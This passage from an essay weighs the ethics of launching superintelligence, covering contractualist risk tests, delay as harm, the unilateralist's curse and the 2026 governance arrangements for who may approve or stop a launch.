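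Scanlon originally took the *ex post* view. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Risks and impositions*, he weighs the objection of someone injured despite reasonable precautions against the objections of people who would lose from stricter rules. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma. If *ex post* objections count, they could rule out most public policy, since almost any large project will hurt someone. If only *ex ante* objections count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from the cost-benefit analysis it is supposed to replace.

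The *ex ante* test could permit a very dangerous launch if Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life after a success applied to everyone. The table gives each person's expected remaining years, assuming that the present risk is 20% and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, leaving about 7% after ten years.

| Person | No launch ever | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
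| Young adult | 60 | 1,120 | 1,300 |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 40 | 1,120 | 1,020 |
| Someone in their early eighties | About 8 | 1,120 | 410 |
| Young adult whom the treatment never reaches | 60 | 48 | 57 |

Compared with never launching, launching now improves the prospects of everyone who would receive the treatment. The young adult's prospects would improve at any risk below about 96%, or below 25% if success added just 20 years of life. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a risk of only 1%, which is a reason to doubt that life expectancy alone measures what a person has to gain.

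The test gives different answers for different people when the alternative is a ten-year delay. The young adult gains 180 years by waiting, while the person in their eighties, who has only about a 30% chance of surviving the ten years, loses 710 years. A contractualist who compared only these two losses would side with the older person and launch now. Someone with a terminal illness would have an even stronger objection to waiting.

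The young adult who never receives the treatment loses about 12 years of life expectancy if the launch happens now. If a risk is permissible only when it improves everyone's prospects, that one person's objection is enough to block the launch. If contractualists instead look for the largest individual loss, the objection fails, because the person in their eighties would lose 1,112 years if nobody ever launched. Contractualists could also object to making people risk their lives for a benefit that others have kept from them, but that objection relies on fairness as well as prospects.

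*Ex ante* contractualism tends to favour people at high risk even when a different policy would save more lives. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses this conflict in medicine, where a doctor may have to choose between helping a few patients in great danger and slightly lowering the risk for a whole population. At a 20% risk, a year of safety work would lower everyone's chance of dying in a launch by two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths. About 62 million people would die during that year. Counting lives favours waiting, but the people most likely to die that year have the strongest individual objections to it. (Bostrom's average person has about three times today's actual yearly death rate, because his model spreads the danger of old age evenly over life.)

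Frick thinks it can be wrong to impose a risk even when doing so improves everyone's prospects. Suppose a government chose people by lottery for fatal medical experiments, and the results were so useful that, before the draw, the scheme raised everyone's life expectancy. After the draw, someone would have to kill a particular person who no longer had anything to gain. Frick would forbid this because he thinks each step must be justifiable to each person. An AI launch has no such later step, so it could pass his test.

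The test also has trouble with compensation after an accident. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. If accepting the risk was in their interest at the time, it is unclear what they can still complain about. The same problem arises for people who survive a limited AI failure but suffer losses, and for patients who lose years of life because of a justified delay.

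### When everyone would die together

Suppose two products each expose every person in the world to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The first kills people independently of one another, so the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. The second kills either everyone or nobody. The expected number of deaths is about 8,000 for both.

If *ex ante* contractualists consider only survival, they have no reason to prefer either product. For *ex post* contractualists, the first product is certain to kill thousands of people who would have an objection to it, while the second might end humanity but will probably leave nobody with an objection. If they discount an objection by the chance that anybody will have it, the second product is about a million times less objectionable, which few people would accept. If they don't discount at all, no benefit could justify even the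 tiniest chance of killing someone, and ordinary life again becomes impossible.

The second product, which gambles with everybody's life, is fairer in one narrow sense, because everyone shares the same fate and nobody gains from anyone else's death. With the first product, the survivors benefit from something that killed others.

However, if everyone died, the loss would be greater than that of eight billion individual lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants. This reasoning depends on caring about future people.

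Someone who counts only people alive today can also think the second product is worse. Many people want their children, their work and their country to outlast them. Most of this survives when one person dies alone, but when everyone dies, each person loses it along with their life. Even an *ex ante* test that includes these interests should therefore treat the second product as more dangerous.

### Is delay a harm?

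A failed launch would kill people, while a delay would let people die waiting for a cure. Utilitarians see no difference in principle between these deaths, but many other philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a death that someone allows counts a tenth as much as one they cause, the delay that balances a 1% risk grows from 471 days to almost 13 years.

A developer that waits usually allows harm rather than causes it. It did not cause the patients' illnesses, and it leaves them no worse off than if it had never existed. It may still have a duty to help, as a bystander with a rope has a duty to throw it to a drowning swimmer. This duty is strong when helping is easy and safe. A company that has excellent evidence that its alignment solution works, but holds back the system to drive up the price, is like a bystander who bargains over the rope. A company that waits because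 the system might harm other people has a much better defence.

Unlike a company that delays its own launch, a government that forbids one stops others from helping. Holding back a swimmer who is about to rescue someone is normally worse than staying on the shore, so the sick seem to have a stronger complaint against the government than against the company. The same would apply to a developer that paused its own work and then lobbied for a law to stop its rivals.

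But blocking help is not always wrong. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the rising tide. Another person is trapped on the road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Foot thought the driver must not do it. A police officer who stopped the car would not wrong the five, since they have no right to a rescue that kills someone else.

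A ban on launching AI therefore wrongs the sick only if the launch would have been permissible. If the launch would impose an unacceptable risk on everyone else, the government is in the position of the police officer. To show that a launch is permissible, people who favor launching early must show that it is fair to those it endangers, not just that patients would die without it. Foot's case is simpler than the real one because the driver is certain to kill the man on the road. Ambulance drivers only risk killing someone, and the law often lets them take that risk.

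New evidence can change whether a ban on advanced AI is justified, even if the law stays the same. The ban protects people while good tests show a serious danger, but if later tests show that the alignment solution works, it prevents a permissible rescue. A government therefore has a duty to keep reviewing the evidence, and this duty is stronger than a private company's because the government has also stopped everyone else from acting. It should also avoid blocking safer kinds of help, such as narrow medical AI.

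Aaronson cites the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s as a warning. The activists believed they were saving the world, but he argues that by making nuclear power expensive they increased fossil fuel use and helped cause the climate crisis. One of his readers replied that many activists must have expected oil to run out soon anyway and could not have foreseen this. If both are right, the activists did great harm by blocking a technology but do not deserve all the blame for it. The comparison is also limited because they were choosing between energy sources rather than weighing a cure against a risk of extinction.

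### Where the theories agree and divide

On several accounts of acceptable risk, unequal benefits and lack of control make a risk harder to justify. Suppose two launches each carry a 1% risk of killing everyone. In the first, the developer decides alone and sells the resulting treatments to whoever can pay. In the second, everyone has an enforceable right to the treatments, and representatives of the people at risk can stop the launch. Hansson would prefer the second because it shares the benefits fairly, and Maheshwari and Nyholm because it limits the developer's power. For contractualists, fewer people would have a reason to object to it. Utilitarians do not value equal shares for their own sake, but they would usually agree, because medicine does more good when it reaches everyone and because outside checks can catch mistakes.

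These views disagree about whether the better launch is permissible. A utilitarian who counts only people alive today might accept a risk of 1%, or much more, if the cures were good enough and waiting would not make the launch much safer. Frick's test could also allow the launch. A utilitarian who counts future generations would wait, and so would someone who believes in a strict right against risk. Hansson's condition and the domination account would remove two serious objections to the launch, but neither sets a maximum acceptable risk.

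Moral theories also disagree about what anyone owes the patients who would die during a delay. For a utilitarian, their deaths count as much as deaths from a failed launch, whether a company chooses to wait or a government forbids the launch. If allowing harm is less serious than doing it, and a ban counts as doing harm, a company may wait longer for a small gain in safety than a government may force it to. Under Hansson's approach, the government would have to justify the ban to the patients by showing that they too had a fair share in the system that made them wait.

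## Whether one company or government may decide for everyone

A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will wrongs him, even if he needed the operation, because the choice was his. A company could wrong people in the same way even if its launch went well and the treatments reached everyone.

Who has the right to decide would matter less if people could check beforehand whether an alignment solution works. A trial comes close to doing this for a drug, but specialists will probably still disagree about an alignment solution on the day of the launch, so someone has to settle whose judgement counts.

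### Asking eight billion people

In medicine, a doctor explains the risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman likewise may not risk other people's lives without asking them, but he thinks this rule doesn't work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person can refuse, a single refusal stops the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the large projects that made the world richer. Hansson (2006), whom Häggström quotes, thinks an arrangement in which people can't refuse shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

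Häggström's closest parallel is geoengineering, which the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discussed in 2016. A country that sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would change the weather for people who had voted against the plan or never heard of it, and they could not move somewhere with the old climate.

Häggström therefore asks for collective consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it. In a later essay, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom's timing paper does not mention consent, and calls the omission elitist. Bostrom partly answers this in his reply to Kulveit, where he says that one can study people's interests without saying who should decide. A paper about launch dates need not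 include a theory of government. But someone with the power to launch could read the dates as permission, and Häggström worries that Amodei might.

People who vote no would still bear the risk, so by Hansson's standard majority consent does not improve their position. A vote gives them a fair say in the decision, which is a weaker protection than a right to refuse. Voting may protect the seriously ill even less. In the timing models, young adults do best by waiting for a much lower risk than the old or the dying should accept, and there are many more young adults. If everyone voted only in their own narrow interest, the young would outvote the dying until most of today's patients had died.

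Nobody knows how to hold such a vote either. There is no system for voting worldwide, opinion polls don't count as consent, and billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out. Voters could hardly study every new model before its release. It would be more realistic to ask them to approve rules on how much risk is allowed, who tests the systems, who can stop a launch and who shares the benefits. Democracies already treat medicines this way. Voters don't approve each new antibiotic, but they can replace the government whose agency does.

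### One optimist out of five

Letting each developer decide for itself would be dangerous even if they all meant well and nobody else had a right to be consulted. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people want the best for everyone, and any of them can take a certain action alone, but each sometimes misjudges whether it would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overvalued the prize most.

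Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a faulty alignment solution to be safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is 41%. With ten equally reliable developers, that chance rises to 65%.

The curse also applies when any one of the five can block a solution. If the solution works but each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it unsafe, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it and people go without it. A majority rule makes it much less likely that the group accepts an unsafe solution or blocks a working one.

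| Rule | Chance of accepting a solution that fails | Chance of blocking a solution that works |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may launch | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The table covers a single decision, but developers can reconsider. Suppose the five make a new, independent judgement every year. If all of them must agree, a working solution is launched about eight months later on average. If any one of them may launch, a faulty solution has a 79% chance of being launched by the third yearly review. Dying patients could lose their lives during those eight months, but the survivors would get the treatment, whereas nobody would be left to reconsider after a fatal launch.

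These figures hold only if the developers judge independently, but real developers read the same papers and run similar tests. If all five would make the same mistake, the chance of error is 10% under every rule, so voting does not help. An evaluator with a different method would then be more useful than a sixth developer with the same one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity": a person in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own judgement suggests. To follow it, the members of the group can talk and pool their evidence. If they can't talk, each can work out what the others' restraint implies. Each can also defer to what the group would decide, for example by majority vote, while privately disagreeing. The principle also applies to a lone objector who can block a decision.

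The adjustment can be very large. A developer that starts from even odds, and whose judgements are right 90% of the time, should be 90% confident when it concludes that a solution works. If it then learns that four equally reliable rivals have examined the same solution and judged it unsafe, the chance that the solution works falls to one in 730.

Rivals may hold back for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, so their inaction isn't always evidence of danger. The principle is also advice for people who want what is best for everyone. A developer that mainly wants to win has no reason to follow it, so a law would have to require it.

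### Four defences of deciding alone

Developers most often defend going ahead by saying that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on how they build it, and that authoritarian states must not be first. He adds that carefully built systems may be among the best defences against careless ones.

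Suppose a careful developer's launch carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries 15%, and the rival will launch unless the careful developer's system stops it. If the system fails to stop the rival, the world faces both risks, so going first reduces the total risk only if the system has at least a 30% chance of succeeding. A system that can stop rivals also gives its owner power over everyone else, so the owner needs more authorisation than before.

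Any of the five developers can claim to be more careful than the others, but at most one can be the most careful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less effectively.

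According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American developers are usually no more than a few months apart, and no more than a year ahead of Chinese models. If so, fear of China is a good reason for American companies not to wait ten years by themselves, but a poor reason to refuse to wait three months. It also doesn't explain why the company should be the one to decide how long to wait.

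A second defence, that people consent by using the product, does not cover everyone at risk. Someone who signs up for a chatbot agrees to the terms of service only for themselves, and cannot accept a risk for a neighbour who has never used it. Cancelling the subscription would not make the user any safer from a catastrophe either. In the incidents of 2026, the harm came during testing, before there were any customers who could have consented.

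Companies can also point out that elected governments know what the companies are doing and allow it. This is a serious argument, since democracies don't expect a business to win a public vote before it opens. But a legislature hasn't approved a new danger just because it hasn't dealt with it. American voters may now be pressing Congress to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

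That is closer to the kind of election Häggström wanted than any earlier American one. But the poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. Lau and colleagues also think it is still unclear what the new majority will do. Even a clear instruction from these voters would come from a country with about 4% of the world's people.

The last defence of deciding for everyone is that waiting also decides for others, which is true. A patient who dies during a delay had no more say than a bystander killed by a launch. But a company that waits usually decides only for itself, because other companies and governments can still act. The exception is a company with the only working solution. Waiting also leaves the decision open for everyone who lives long enough to take part in it.

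A ban or treaty stops everyone, so governments that impose one need the same kind of standing as a company that launches superintelligence. If they banned it for 20 years without hearing from patients, Häggström's complaint against Altman would apply to them as well.

### Whether company staff share the public's values

Another complaint is that the people making these decisions have unusual moral views. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many AI staff are utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing. It argues that if AI systems could be conscious and much happier than people, a utilitarian might accept human extinction to make room for them. It calls leaving AI development to people with this worldview "profoundly undemocratic".

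The numbers behind this are very weak. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, has estimated that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers cites no survey, sample or method for either figure. "AI professionals" could also include many people with no influence over a launch. The rest of the evidence largely shows who knows whom, through family ties, a shared house and past involvement in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. The essay acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction.

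A utilitarian who counts future generations would accept a long delay, but one who cared mainly about future AI systems might be less worried about a launch that killed people and left happy machines behind. So staff with similar moral theories could want opposite things.

The proposed remedies raise problems too. One proposal is for the US government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. Officials who screened researchers for their moral beliefs would exercise the kind of unchecked power criticized in the essay. Another proposal is to train AI on "Eigenism", a theory that weights other people's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to oneself, but voters haven't chosen that theory either.

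The complaint is more convincing without the estimates. Nobody elected the few thousand people who work on the most advanced systems, however decent their values, and many of them own shares that would rise in value after a successful launch. Replacing them with people whose opinions are more ordinary would not change either fact.

### Who can stop a launch now

In the United States, a company still largely decides for itself whether to accept an alignment solution, under rules it can rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for more dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.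 People outside Anthropic who had relied on the pledge had no vote on the change.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a reason for keeping such policies flexible. He writes that a fixed list of requirements drawn up in advance can direct 95% of a company's compliance effort to things that matter little, while missing some of the biggest dangers. That is a good argument for revising the rules as evidence comes in, but it has little bearing on whether the company alone should revise them.

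In November, by contrast, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but outsiders still can't tell whether it is long enough.

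Outside evaluators can narrow this gap. Anthropic and later OpenAI promised to give some of them access similar to employees'. METR's researchers have reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI reports that they estimated the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Without them, the public would have had to rely on the company's own account. However, Mowshowitz writes that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. An evaluator's report also can't stop a launch.

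In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to test those controls, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's own board, so the company still decides whether to launch.

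The companies met officials on 3 December to agree deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. These deadlines are promises, and missing one would not break the law.

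Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Patients might be heard as consumers or through an interest group. The list does not obviously include people abroad, and consultation does not give anyone a vote.

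The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. But the Commission's powers mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so it could keep a dangerous model off that market and still fail to protect Europeans from a catastrophe that began in California.

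American states have mainly required disclosure. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency measures that Anthropic supported. An audit requirement would go further by having an outsider check the company's claims. It would not stop a launch, though, unless the law also gave someone the power to act on a bad result.

How much states can add depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill covering developers that train the largest models, would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full revised text has not appeared. Unless Congress passes the bill before new members take their seats in January, its sponsors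 will have to reintroduce it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the federal government has so far tried to override state laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, opposes broad federal control but accepts that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His argument can be extended to countries, because a catastrophe would cross national borders too.

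| Who decides | What they can do about a launch | Who has a formal say |
|---|---|---|
| A company under its own policy | Launch, pause, resume or rewrite the policy | Directors and shareholders; at Anthropic, also an independent trust |
| A company that signed the White House accord | The same, after checks by an auditor | The same people; the auditor advises |
| European Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | EU citizens, through their governments and the European Parliament |
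| US states with transparency laws | Require disclosure and fine companies | Residents of the state |

None of these arrangements gives a farmer in Malawi a say. He has some indirect protection if Europe or California makes a developer more careful, but he can't ask either of them to act.

### Proposals for sharing the decision

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, would give scientists and the public a joint veto over developing superintelligence. Its more than 100,000 signatories call for a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably.

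The statement protects well against accepting a solution too early because both conditions must hold. It carries a high risk of accepting one too late, for the same reason that requiring unanimity among the five developers does. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, which country's public counts, or what happens if Americans agree and Indians do not. If "broad" meant nearly everyone, a small group of sceptical specialists could keep a working solution from patients for years. The risk of delay would be much lower if it meant two-thirds.

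In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI development rather than banning it. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law hindered them. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He writes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that society "must have a say" in how people use AI.

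That say would come mostly through governments. In his June essay, Amodei wanted the US government to be able to block a model that outside testers found too dangerous. This would apply only to hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with safeguards against political favouritism. He worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. In November he went further and called for a law that could also block the training of models whose capabilities outran their safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

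Poorer countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of AI's benefits. He wants a coalition of democracies to share those benefits, partly by harmonising medical approvals so that new drugs spread faster, which would address delays like those that long kept HIV drugs from African patients. But the coalition would also deny advanced chips to adversaries and make clear what countries would lose by staying outside. A country could join only by meeting standards set by the founding members, and until it joined, its people would share the danger from AI but have no vote on the coalition's decisions.

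In a 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to punish workers for criticism, and to let them report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. Their proposal would make it harder for a company to base a decision on information that only its managers had seen, but it wouldn't change who decides. California has since given some AI workers legal protection, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce a similar proposal in Utah.

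Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, instead ask how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would work out such thresholds before a summit in Paris the following February, but that summit ended without any. Raman and colleagues recommend that companies and governments set the thresholds together with a wider group of people, and leave a margin of safety because the estimates are so uncertain.

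Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would stop a company from measuring a risk first and then deciding that it was acceptable. The threshold would still depend on whom the organisers invited. Raman and colleagues consulted academics, companies, civil society and government officials on their own recommendations, at a meeting in Berkeley and an online workshop. This was a reasonable way to improve a paper, but the group was much too narrow to choose a level of risk for the whole world.

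| Proposal | People in other countries | The sick and the poor | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Might count as part of "the public" | No separate voice | A petition without legal force |
| Amodei's plan | Represented if their government joins | Promised benefits, but no seat | Evaluators at work; US–China incident hotline announced; no federal law |
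| Employees' letter | No role | No role | Partly reflected in California law |
| Thresholds set by many groups | Depends on who is invited | Depends on who is invited | No agreed international threshold |

AIDS patients once had no formal role in American drug research. In 1990, after protests by ACT UP and others, the government's AIDS trials network opened its committees to people with the disease. They could question which drugs researchers tested and who could join a trial, but they had no veto. A body that ruled on AI launches could similarly reserve seats for seriously ill people and for countries that have no AI developers of their own. It could also make any delay expire after a year unless the members voted to renew it, so the healthy members would regularly have to justify the delay to the seriously ill ones.
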